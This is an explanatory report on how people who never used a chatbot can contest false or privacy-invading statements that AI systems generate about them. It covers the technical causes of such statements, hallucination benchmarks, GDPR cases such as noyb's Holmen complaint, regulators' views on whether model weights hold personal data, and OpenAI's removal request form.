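# How people can contest what AI systems say about them: complaints from non-users

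## How AI systems come to say false things about people who never used them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and search summaries such as Google's AI Overviews answer questions about named people and firms. Some of the answers are false and can do real damage, for example when a prospective employer reads of a conviction that never happened. The person or firm described has often never used the system. In this report, a non-user is a person or firm that complains as the subject of an AI system's answers rather than as a customer of the system. Someone who hears about a false answer and then queries the chatbot to see it is still a non-user, because the complaint is about the answers other people receive.

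These disputes often involve defamation law or the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Defamation is a false statement of fact, passed to at least one other person, that harms someone's reputation. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. The organisation that decides why and how to process that data is called the controller, and its duties include correcting the data (rectification) and deleting it (erasure). The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so a firm with the same grievance has to rely on other law. Under either body of law, the outcome can depend heavily on notice, which is a message telling the developer (the company that builds the model or runs the product) that a particular statement is false or unlawful.

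Most chatbots put a thumbs-down button under each answer, but it is of little use to a non-user whom the answer describes falsely. That person would recognize the error but does not see the answer, and the user who asked usually doesn't know enough about them to tell that it is false. Each output (the text a system returns to one query) appears in a private conversation and has no fixed address that its subject could look up or send to a lawyer. The next person to ask may get different text, because these systems usually pick their words partly at random and small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. People therefore tend to discover false statements about themselves by accident, through a friend, a customer or a casual search for their own name, and they may then be unable to reproduce them.

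A developer that takes such complaints seriously has to receive the report, possibly from someone with no account and only a screenshot. It then has to verify who is complaining and whether the statement is false, act on the complaint, and confirm, for itself and for the complainant, that the statement has stopped appearing. The actions it can take depend on how the false statement arose.

### Three sources of a false statement

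A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, the system uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not involve looking up a file on the person in question. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts this with a search engine, whose index points to documents stored elsewhere. The operator of a search engine can remove an entry from the index, but a model's associations are spread across its weights, with no link back to the text that produced them.

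Training text repeats the same facts about a head of state thousands of times, so the model assigns most of the probability to the correct continuation. A private person's name may appear twice or never. The model still generates a next word, based on what usually follows in similar sentences about people with similar names. The resulting claims are invented from the model's weights, but they read as smoothly as the head of state's biography.

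In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 made-up names, for which no right answer existed. The models were generally less consistent about these names than about famous ones, but on some questions they kept converging on a single value, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. One small model, Ministral 8B Instruct, instead spread its answers almost evenly over the alternatives. Models therefore commonly, but not inevitably, invent answers with confidence. Invented answers can also contain true details. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having killed two of his children, but correctly named his home town in the same answer.

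In a merging error, a model attributes true but damaging facts to the wrong person. A model that ties facts to a name cannot reliably distinguish two people who share it. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues point out that a model can attribute facts about a celebrity to people with the same or a similar name. Merging can also happen without a shared name. According to heise, ChatGPT presented a long-serving court reporter as a criminal, having mixed him up with the cases he wrote about. This probably happened because his name appeared next to those crimes in many articles, and a statistical association between a name and a crime does not show who committed it. Firms face the same risk, and two Munich publishers went to court over a merging error in Google's AI Overviews. Adding detail to the query ("Jane Doe from Stuttgart") helps to separate namesakes, though Staufer and colleagues warn that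 the extra detail can push a model towards stereotypes.

The remaining source is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents when a user asks a question, gives the model excerpts from some of the results, and has it write a summary, usually with links. Retrieval prevents some inventions by supplying facts that the weights lack, but it also introduces new errors. The search may return a page about a namesake, which can again lead the model to merge two people. The model may attribute an accusation to the wrong party or report an allegation as a finding. It may also accurately summarize a page that is itself false. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study in which AI Overviews regularly contained incorrect information and facts that the cited sources did not support. Such unsupported claims are a problem for the person described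 because a link under a sentence makes the sentence look checked.

The right remedy depends on how the false statement arose. If the system invented it, there is no publisher to contact, and deleting training documents may achieve nothing if none of them ever contained the claim. The developer can only block the statement in the system's output, change the model's weights, or supply a reliable document whenever somebody asks about the person. If the system merged two people who share a name, the developer needs to make it distinguish them. Deleting the damaging facts would be wrong, since they are true of the other person, and blocking the name would prevent answers about everyone who has it. If the system misread a page, changing the weights does little good while it keeps fetching that page, so the developer needs to exclude the page or put a correction beside it. If the page itself is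 false, the person also has a complaint against its publisher.

Complainants cannot tell where an error came from. Staufer and colleagues list four ways in which a model can produce a statement about someone: it memorised a record, inferred the attribute from context, combined scattered identifiers, or relied on what is typical of the population. The output looks the same in each case. A developer is better placed to find out, at least for retrieval, because it can check its logs (if it keeps them) to see whether the system searched and which pages it used. A complaint form should therefore not require the complainant to identify the source of the error.

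Outdated facts complicate the verify stage. People change jobs and move house, so a statement that was true five years ago may now be false. A complaint about such a statement is fair, but a reviewer who searches the web will probably find support for the old statement. Many attributes also have several correct values at once, such as two employers or three languages.

### True statements that do harm

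Some complaints concern accurate statements, such as when a chatbot gives out a private person's home address. The usual remedies, defamation claims and rectification, fit these complaints badly because both require a false statement. The complainant wants the system to stop giving out the information, but checking the complaint means asking them to confirm the fact they want to keep private.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) asked 155 EU residents how concerned they would be if a popular model knew or fabricated various facts about them. Respondents were most concerned about their phone number (3.62 on a scale of 1 to 4), followed by residence (3.52) and medical condition (3.40). There is little evidence on how readily current products disclose such facts. *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT*, a blog post by the privacy company Kanary, reports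 that xAI's chatbot Grok gives out home addresses on direct request, while systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refuse such blunt requests. Kanary has a commercial interest in alarm about this, so its report needs independent confirmation. Its guess that the model reads the address from the listings of data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details, is plausible. If so, this is a retrieval problem, and the address will keep appearing for as long as the listing stays up and the system keeps reading it.

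### How often models get people wrong

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are the natural place to look for an error rate. OpenAI used to test its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) reports false-answer rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Several generations of models have followed these, so the rates are only of historical interest.

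OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the closest thing to a replacement. OpenAI took questions from two public tests: FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about broad concepts and about objects, including people and places. A second model listed the factual claims in each answer, and copies of that model with web access marked each claim true, false or unsure. GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without web browsing.

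That is a large improvement, but it was measured on people notable enough for a biography test. The training text contains plenty about them, whereas the typical complainant is obscure. Automatic grading also adds some noise. In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that human checkers agreed with its grader's verdicts 75% of the time. When it reviewed the disagreements by hand, it found that the grader tended to have caught more real errors than the humans.

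For obscure people, it probably matters most whether a model declines to answer when it has little information. The same card reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web access. GPT-5's reasoning version answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly. A much smaller model in the same family answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. The smaller model is less useful for looking up facts, but it may be safer for people whom a false answer could harm.

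Anthropic's models show a similar trade-off. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. On questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, a fair stand-in for obscure subjects, it was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong on 12.1%. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, with a slightly lower net score. A net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, giving them equal weight, which may suit a quiz but is less suitable when a wrong answer accuses someone of fraud.

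OpenAI has since changed how it measures hallucinations, the field's word for fluent false statements. The hallucination section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) consists of a single test on cases that users flagged. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI again used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, with identifying details removed. It tested whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both measures. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates do not describe ordinary use.

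Like the thumbs-down button, this test can include only errors that the person asking noticed, so it misses false statements about a stranger that the reader believed. The second measure is still close to what a non-user needs, because it checks whether a specific reported error returns. A developer could run the same check on complaints from the people described.

#### Audits by the people themselves

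Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 adults in 19 EU countries to check what GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, generated about them. Each participant entered their full name into a web tool, chose three of 50 features (such as eye colour, employer or date of birth) and typed in the true values. The tool then queried the model using up to five phrasings of an unfinished sentence, such as "Jane Doe's residence is Ho". Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct on average, but the results varied widely.

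| Feature | Participants who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 |
| Native language | 56 | 43 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 |
| Residence | 24 | 7 |
| Academic degree | 23 | 4 |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 2 |
| Employer | 7 | 1 |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4o did well on traits that have few possible values or that a name tends to reveal, and badly on most of the facts that distinguish one person from another. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% among those who thought it did not. Accuracy was also higher for facts that were online (60.8%) than for those that were not (32.2%). Even so, of the 30 people who checked their occupation, 25 said it could be found on the web, and the model got two right.

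This result does not show that ChatGPT is wrong about ordinary people 55% of the time, because the tool told the model to output only the completed last word. That left no room for "I don't know", and a real chatbot might well have declined to answer. The test was also biased in the other direction, because some fragments gave the model a considerable hint. For each phrasing, the tool sent 20 fragments with random two-character endings and at least one that ended in the first two characters of the true answer, such as "eye colour is bl". Accuracy held up even for less common traits such as blue eyes, which Staufer and Morehouse take as evidence that the model was not merely guessing the majority value, but the hint could also explain it. Participants mostly picked harmless features. Fewer than 3% chose phone number or medical condition, which worried people most in the survey, so the results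 that matter most for complaints rest on a handful of cases.

The participants regarded only 4% of the outputs as privacy violations and were unsure about another 9%. Yet 72% of participants said they would want popular models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Most people seem not to be upset by what a model currently produces about them, but would still like recourse if that changed.

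#### Measuring which facts a model holds

An audit of outputs cannot easily separate what a model has absorbed about a person from what it is guessing. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to get at the difference. It contains more than 5,000 template sentences covering 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to criminal convictions. The test takes a true statement ("Jane's profession is biologist"), swaps in 100 other professions, and checks which version the model finds least surprising. Surprise here is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence, summed over its word fragments $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

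$$\mathrm{NLL}(h,v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $h$ is the person and $v$ the value. On its own this would reward common professions, so Staufer first computes $\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$, with $h_0$ standing for "this person". That difference is large only if the name makes the value more likely than it would be for anyone at all. He then subtracts the average of the same difference for scrambled versions of the name ("Enaj Doe"), to remove whatever the mere look or sound of the name contributes. If the true value still ranks first, the model counts as having learned the fact.

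Staufer applied the test to 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them well known and half not, and to five basic facts about each: occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship. Under his strict count, a model holds a fact only if the true value wins in all eleven phrasings of the sentence. Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B held 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known. Larger models did not necessarily hold more. The 70-billion-parameter version held slightly less about the lesser-known group (18.7%), and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model held none of the five facts for 46 of those 100 people.

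These are small open models, and the figures measure the true facts they hold, not the false statements they make. But the figures do show how quickly the models' knowledge declines as people become less well known. Even the "lesser-known" people in the sample have an entry in a public database, which many complainants will not. When a model holds little about someone, it has to decline to answer, search for information or make something up.

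If only one of the eleven phrasings has to succeed, LLaMA 3.1-8B's score for the well-known group rises from 38.8% under the strict count to more than 80%. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may be the relevant one under the GDPR, where the test is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means. If false associations are as sensitive to phrasing as true ones, a developer that closes a complaint after getting a clean answer to one wording has little evidence that other wordings won't produce the false claim.

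## The Norwegian man ChatGPT called a murderer

The Norwegian in heise's report, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, is not a public figure. He comes from Trondheim, has three sons and has never faced a criminal charge, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), a Vienna non-profit that brings data protection cases, filed on his behalf. Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer described a father whose two boys, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and attempting to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

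None of this happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb adds that the age gap between his sons is close to the one in the story. A neighbour who read the answer would have recognised him. The Decoder notes that the source of these details is unclear. They may be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and any such story would include the number and ages of the children. Or the training data may have included something about the family.

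Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a limit on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

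ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story by the time noyb filed its complaint. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the statement that accompanied the complaint, attributes this to web search, which ChatGPT had begun to use when someone asked who a person was. Coverage of the complaint can't be the reason, because noyb reported the change on the day it filed. noyb still worries that the false data remains in the model, but if the model invented the murders, there may be no stored story to remove, only a tendency to produce some story when a name is unfamiliar. Search can curb that tendency only when it runs, so a product that uses the same model without search lacks this protection.

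The complaint has since moved to Ireland. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally takes the lead. noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's US company makes the decisions about the model. It could find only 22 employees of the Dublin office on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles. The last update on noyb's case page came on 30 June 2025 from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, by then the lead authority. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

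### Blocking a name and correcting a fact

An earlier noyb complaint, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a much smaller error but drew a more informative reply from OpenAI. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint does not name him, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could not correct such data. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by suppressing everything about him. It also did not disclose what data it held on him or where the data came from, which people have a right to know under Article 15 of the GDPR.

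A correction would have changed one date and left ChatGPT able to talk about Schrems, whereas a block also hides his career, his lawsuits and everything else about him that is true. The block does not change the model, so a question that identifies him without using his name might still produce the wrong date. noyb also objects that hiding an error is not enough, because the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others.

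How much the difference matters depends on the person. A block is a poor remedy for Schrems, because people have good reason to ask about his public work. Holmen would lose much less from a block, because the public has no particular need for a chatbot to describe him, and he might well prefer that it not try.

ChatGPT had been telling people that Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, was dead, and in April 2023 he asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) recounts that OpenAI responded with what Hanff took to be a filter on his name. He rejected this and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with all training data about him. OpenAI does not seem to have complied.

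### Applying the GDPR to text that did not exist before

The GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It applies whether or not anyone has complained, and noyb based Holmen's case on it alone. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds. Inaccuracy is not one of those grounds, so a complainant would usually argue that the processing is unlawful because it breaches the accuracy principle. Article 17 also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

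Article 12 requires the controller to tell the person what it has done about a request within one month of receiving it. The controller can take two further months if the request is complex or there are many requests, but it must tell the person about the delay and explain it within the first month. If it refuses to act, it must give its reasons within that month and mention the right to go to a regulator or a court. A stock reply that does not deal with the request would not meet these duties, even if it arrived on time.

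The right to rectification works well when a hospital has recorded the wrong blood group, because someone can find the entry and correct it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the right presumes someone can trace the error to a specific object, which is rarely possible with generated text. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) gives the example of a personnel chatbot that makes up a statement about an employee. The employee may be unable to have the statement rectified or erased, because the company holds no record that contains it.

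The accuracy principle probably fits this problem best. Each time ChatGPT writes a sentence about a named man, it uses his data, so a false answer tomorrow is a new problem even if OpenAI has deleted today's. It is harder to decide which steps are reasonable. No developer can check in advance every sentence a model might write about every living person. Once Holmen has complained, however, OpenAI knows the exact claim to look for, and asking the model about him in a few dozen different ways takes very little effort. A complaint ought therefore to raise the legal standard OpenAI has to meet.

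noyb goes further. OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people, and the complaint treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle at all. That seems too strong, given that the principle asks for reasonable steps and not for perfection. noyb is on firmer ground when it argues that a disclaimer cannot stand in for those steps. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not tell a reader that this particular man killed nobody.

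It is harder to say what rectification would require. OpenAI could edit the saved conversation in which Holmen read about the murders, but that wouldn't change the answers other people get, so the right is only useful to him if it covers future answers. Even then, his case differs from that of Schrems. OpenAI could replace Schrems's wrong birthday with the correct one, but Holmen was never convicted, so there is no correct conviction to substitute. An accurate answer would leave out the crime or state that ChatGPT has no information about him, which means that rectifying the statement is the same as erasing it.

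Erasure from a language model is hard to prove. As Binns and Edwards explain, someone who removes a fact from a simple database can try every possible query and confirm that none returns it. Nobody can do that with a language model, which accepts any text as a query and may answer the same query differently each time. A developer can test a sample of questions and report how often the claim came up, but cannot show that it will never appear again.

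The one-month deadline is realistic for adding a filter or changing what the system retrieves, but much less realistic for a change that has to wait for the next model. Article 18 helps with this delay by letting a person who disputes the accuracy of data demand that the controller restrict its use while checking it. A temporary block fits that provision well, even when a permanent one would be bad.

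Meyerdierks and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) considers whether an invented statement is personal data before turning to accuracy, and concludes that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that test, a user who asks for a detective story and gets a murderer with a real person's name may not have received personal data about that person. ChatGPT's statement about Holmen seems more clearly to be personal data, because he asked a factual question and the answer gave his full name and home town in the tone of a news report.

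### Whether the weights contain personal data

OpenAI's offer to block the birth date but not correct it raises the question of whether a model's weights contain personal data, which has divided regulators and scholars. If the weights do, the rights to rectification and erasure extend to the model; otherwise, those rights cover only what goes into the system and what comes out.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the German city-state's data protection authority, took the narrower view in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this view on how models handle text, which they first cut into fragments called tokens. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments identifies anyone, and training only adjusts numbers that capture how fragments relate to one another across all the text. The EU's Court of Justice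 has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or something that belongs to them.

Researchers have extracted training text, including personal details, from models, but Hamburg doubts that this changes the legal position. EU law counts information as personal only if somebody could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. The authority considers extraction attacks expensive, technically demanding and possibly illegal. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

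Binns and Edwards reject most of this. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor, has a personal interest in the subject, having found a quotation he never gave on a clickbait website, apparently written by AI, which placed him at Cambridge. He and Edwards point out that the models behind ChatGPT at the time treated "Müller" as a single token. More importantly, a model's representation of each token depends on the words around it, so "Müller" after "Thomas" and "Müller" after "Gerd" lead towards two different footballers. They also argue that it doesn't matter that people cannot read the weights, because people cannot read an encrypted file either, and the law still treats the file as personal data for anyone who holds the key. Finally, they note that the GDPR covers every kind of processing, not only storage.

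Suppose the training text never mentions a Mia Müller, but loose associations with her first name and surname lead the model to write that she lied. Binns and Edwards concede that this invented statement may not refer to anyone, even if real people have that name. Hamburg may therefore be right about people who have no presence online. Holmen could be one of them if the correct details in ChatGPT's answer about him were guesses. The output identified him either way, but guesses would weaken the argument that the model itself held data about him.

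Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, also argue that weights can be personal data. They note that a model, unlike a statistical report, can be queried by typing in a person's name, and that partly wrong information can still identify someone. They also edited the weights of GPT-J 6B, a small open model, so that it would complete a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit worked on that sentence and didn't change an unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower, but the model still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in other words. They take the experiment as proof that the model stores personal data. It does show that an engineer can locate the association in the weights and act on it. It is equally good evidence that a correction can easily miss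 other phrasings, and it tested only a very famous person. Nolte and colleagues list Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) and Leiser and Dechesne (2020) among the scholars who disagree with them.

Others don't give one answer for all models. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) sees the prompt as what makes identification possible, and would ask of each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, also takes a case-by-case view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights. It considers a model anonymous only if, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, there is an insignificant likelihood both that a person could extract training data about individuals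 directly from the model and that ordinary queries would bring out such data, intentionally or not.

This test will be hard for large chatbots to pass. The Board considers that a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. It also mentions that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, so an error is no defence. But the test concerns people whose data was used in training, so it does not settle the position of anyone else.

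#### What each view means for the remedy

Hamburg's paper discusses a case much like Holmen's, in which a person types their own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information. It concludes that the person can demand access, rectification and, where the conditions apply, erasure, at least for the input and output. So Holmen would have a claim even under the view most favourable to developers, but he could not demand a change to the model. A filter, or a reliable page that the system retrieves whenever someone asks about him, would be enough if it kept the false claim out of the answers.

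On that view, the duty falls on whoever runs the chatbot, but many companies build products on the same model. If ten of them give the same false answer, the person may have to find and complain to all ten. A correction to the model's weights would reach every product that adopted the corrected version.

Under the EDPB's approach, a developer that claims its model is anonymous must document this, and the authority must check the documentation. If the claim fails, the law applies to the weights too, and noyb's objection to merely hiding false data becomes much stronger. Companies that use the model also take on more work. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* describes a position opposed to Hamburg's, under which a company must check, before using a model, whether personal data could come out of it and, if so, whether the training was lawful. It says this check is likely to take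 considerable effort.

Scholars who believe the weights contain personal data do not demand a new model for every complaint, though removing the data would be the obvious remedy. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is often impossible in practice, and accept that some developers may be able to filter outputs instead. Binns and Edwards consider filters, standing instructions to the model and retrieval brittle because they leave the underlying associations in place. They prefer unlearning, which makes a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, or model editing, which changes what it states about one subject.

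They also try to estimate how many people such methods could serve. In the unlearning experiments they cite, a model's general performance suffered most within the first 0.8 million forgotten documents. If forgetting people is roughly like forgetting documents, they reason, performance would drop significantly once requests reached the hundreds of thousands. They recognise that the comparison is loose, because one document may mention many people and one person may appear in many documents. Google handled about 3 million requests to delist search results, the equivalent for a search engine, in five years. They expect forgetting to work best for people with enough information about them on the web for a model to know them, but not so much that removing it becomes impractical. They include Binns himself in that group.

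Since developers may not be able to satisfy every request this way, Binns and Edwards suggest a proportionality test that weighs how serious the violation is and how much harm the false claim does. This seems sensible, since an invented double murder would justify an expensive fix, even one that made the model somewhat worse, while a wrong birthday usually would not. But the test should not let a developer use the cost of changing the weights as an excuse for doing nothing when a cheaper measure would stop most people from seeing the claim.

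### No ruling so far

No EU regulator or court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a developer must rectify what a model generates about a person. Italy's authority cited inaccuracy when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB then set up a task force on the chatbot. According to Binns and Edwards, early signs from the task force pointed to disclaimers and to telling users that the output is probabilistic. They consider both inadequate because people will believe the systems more as the systems improve. The EDPB's opinion did not settle the question either, since the Irish authority had asked it about anonymity, the legal basis for using data, and the effects of unlawful training, but not about correcting outputs.

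The Irish Data Protection Commission now has Holmen's complaint and could settle the matter. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The chapter of observations on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. The report is about supervising companies rather than deciding individual complaints, so the omission is little indication of how the Commission will rule. Until it does, developers and complainants can still dispute whether the law requires more than a block.

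## The request forms developers offer to non-users

While the Irish authority considers Holmen's complaint, anyone else in his position still has to start with the developer. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 without a way for non-users to opt out of OpenAI's use of their data, as the company later confirmed to Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI added one only after that authority intervened.

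### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the authority, usually called the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its reasons included a leak of users' chat titles and payment details, and the false information ChatGPT gave about people. Twelve days later it offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists all nine.

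Several of the conditions concerned age checks or the data of ChatGPT's own users, but others protected people who had never used it. OpenAI had to publish a notice telling them how it used their data for training, and give them a tool on its website for objecting to that use. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the statement announcing the conditions, required this tool to be easily accessible. OpenAI also had to give them a tool for getting personal data corrected when ChatGPT generated it wrongly, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

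The last condition required OpenAI to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask to have it erased. Without the campaign, non-users would have been unlikely to learn that the tools existed, because they had no reason to visit OpenAI's website.

On 28 April, OpenAI reported back that it had set up an email address and a form for objection and erasure. The Garante had also asked for a way to get errors corrected. OpenAI said it was still researching that problem and that people could meanwhile send correction requests through the same address and form. The Garante lifted the ban that day anyway, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* mentions the erasure of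 information that people consider inaccurate in its summary of OpenAI's measures, but not its correction.

### The fine and the court ruling

For the campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page. The order required it to agree the content with the Garante first, but it did not. The Garante considered these measures far too little to reach the public and noted that non-users had received no other information.

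In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data leak to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before ChatGPT launched, had no age checks, and had not run the earlier campaign properly. It also found that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, and had told non-users nothing. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, but in judging how serious the violations were, the Garante considered the whole population potentially affected, since anyone might have information about them on the web.

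The decision contains no finding on accuracy, the issue that matters most to someone like Holmen. The Garante had accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle, and OpenAI had replied that it warned users about errors and was working to reduce them. The Garante called the problem far from resolved. It cited the EDPB's ChatGPT task force, which had stated in its final report that warning users about unreliable answers does not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. That position is firmer than the early signs that worried Binns and Edwards. But ChatGPT was still producing errors in February 2024, when OpenAI became established in Ireland, so the Garante treated the violation as continuing and ordered the case documents sent to the Irish authority.

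The Garante kept the other charges because it considered those violations already complete by then. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, including the fine and the new campaign. Following a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, the court held that when a company sets up its main or only EU establishment, any case still pending against it moves to the authority in that country, even if the violation has ended. The Garante should therefore have handed over the whole case in February 2024. Having accepted this argument, the court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had informed non-users properly. It annulled only the 2024 decision, not the 2023 conditions.

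The ruling also shows that a national authority can do little for a resident once a developer has an establishment elsewhere in the EU. The GDPR still lets it take urgent provisional measures and handle cases that substantially affect people only in its own country, but the court found that neither exception applied to the Italian case. A false story about one Norwegian seems to fit the second exception better, but Holmen's complaint still went to the regulator in Dublin.

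### How OpenAI said it handles requests

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante removed the decision from its website before the court annulled it. The text is still useful as a record of how OpenAI explained its procedures to a regulator.

At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said that when it granted an erasure request, ChatGPT would stop returning the data in conversations and OpenAI would filter the data out of the training material for future models. A dedicated team reviewed the requests. OpenAI did not claim to remove anything from the current model, arguing that the data "dematerialises" once training has cut the text into tokens. This is close to the Hamburg authority's view that weights contain no personal data.

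OpenAI said it would first try to correct an error through further training aimed at that error. If that was not possible, it would filter the information out of the answers. Schrems's date of birth was apparently a case for filtering, since OpenAI told him it could not correct it. The decision gives no figures on how often the training worked, so it is hard to tell how often errors could be corrected in practice.

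The Garante also asked what happened when someone wanted to correct information from news reports. OpenAI answered that it told users the date at which each model's data ended. This does very little for the person described. If a newspaper reported a man's arrest before that date and his acquittal after it, a general notice would not tell a reader that he had been acquitted. OpenAI said it was considering partnerships with publishers to bring current news into ChatGPT, which might help when an acquittal made the news.

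OpenAI also argued that it had received no complaints or rights requests between November 2022 and March 2023, so users had presumably suffered no harm. This is weak evidence about users and weaker evidence about everyone else. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time covered only data collected from users, and non-users had no opt-out. People are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a company holds data about them or that its chatbot describes them. For the same reason, a low number of complaints to any developer is weak evidence that its model rarely gets people wrong.

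### What OpenAI's form asks for in 2026

OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the current procedure. The company's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and *US privacy policy* (2026) add some details.

| Question | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Who may file | The person described or an authorised representative |
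| Account needed | No |
| Evidence | The personal details that appear, links to the ChatGPT conversations, detailed reasons, proof of identity and a contact email |
| Countries | The help page refers to "some privacy laws", including the GDPR; both privacy policies invite requests about inaccurate output |
| Remedy | OpenAI stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers; the privacy policies also mention correction |
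| Deadline | None stated |
| How OpenAI decides | Case by case, weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest |
| Challenging a refusal | Complaint to the local data protection authority |

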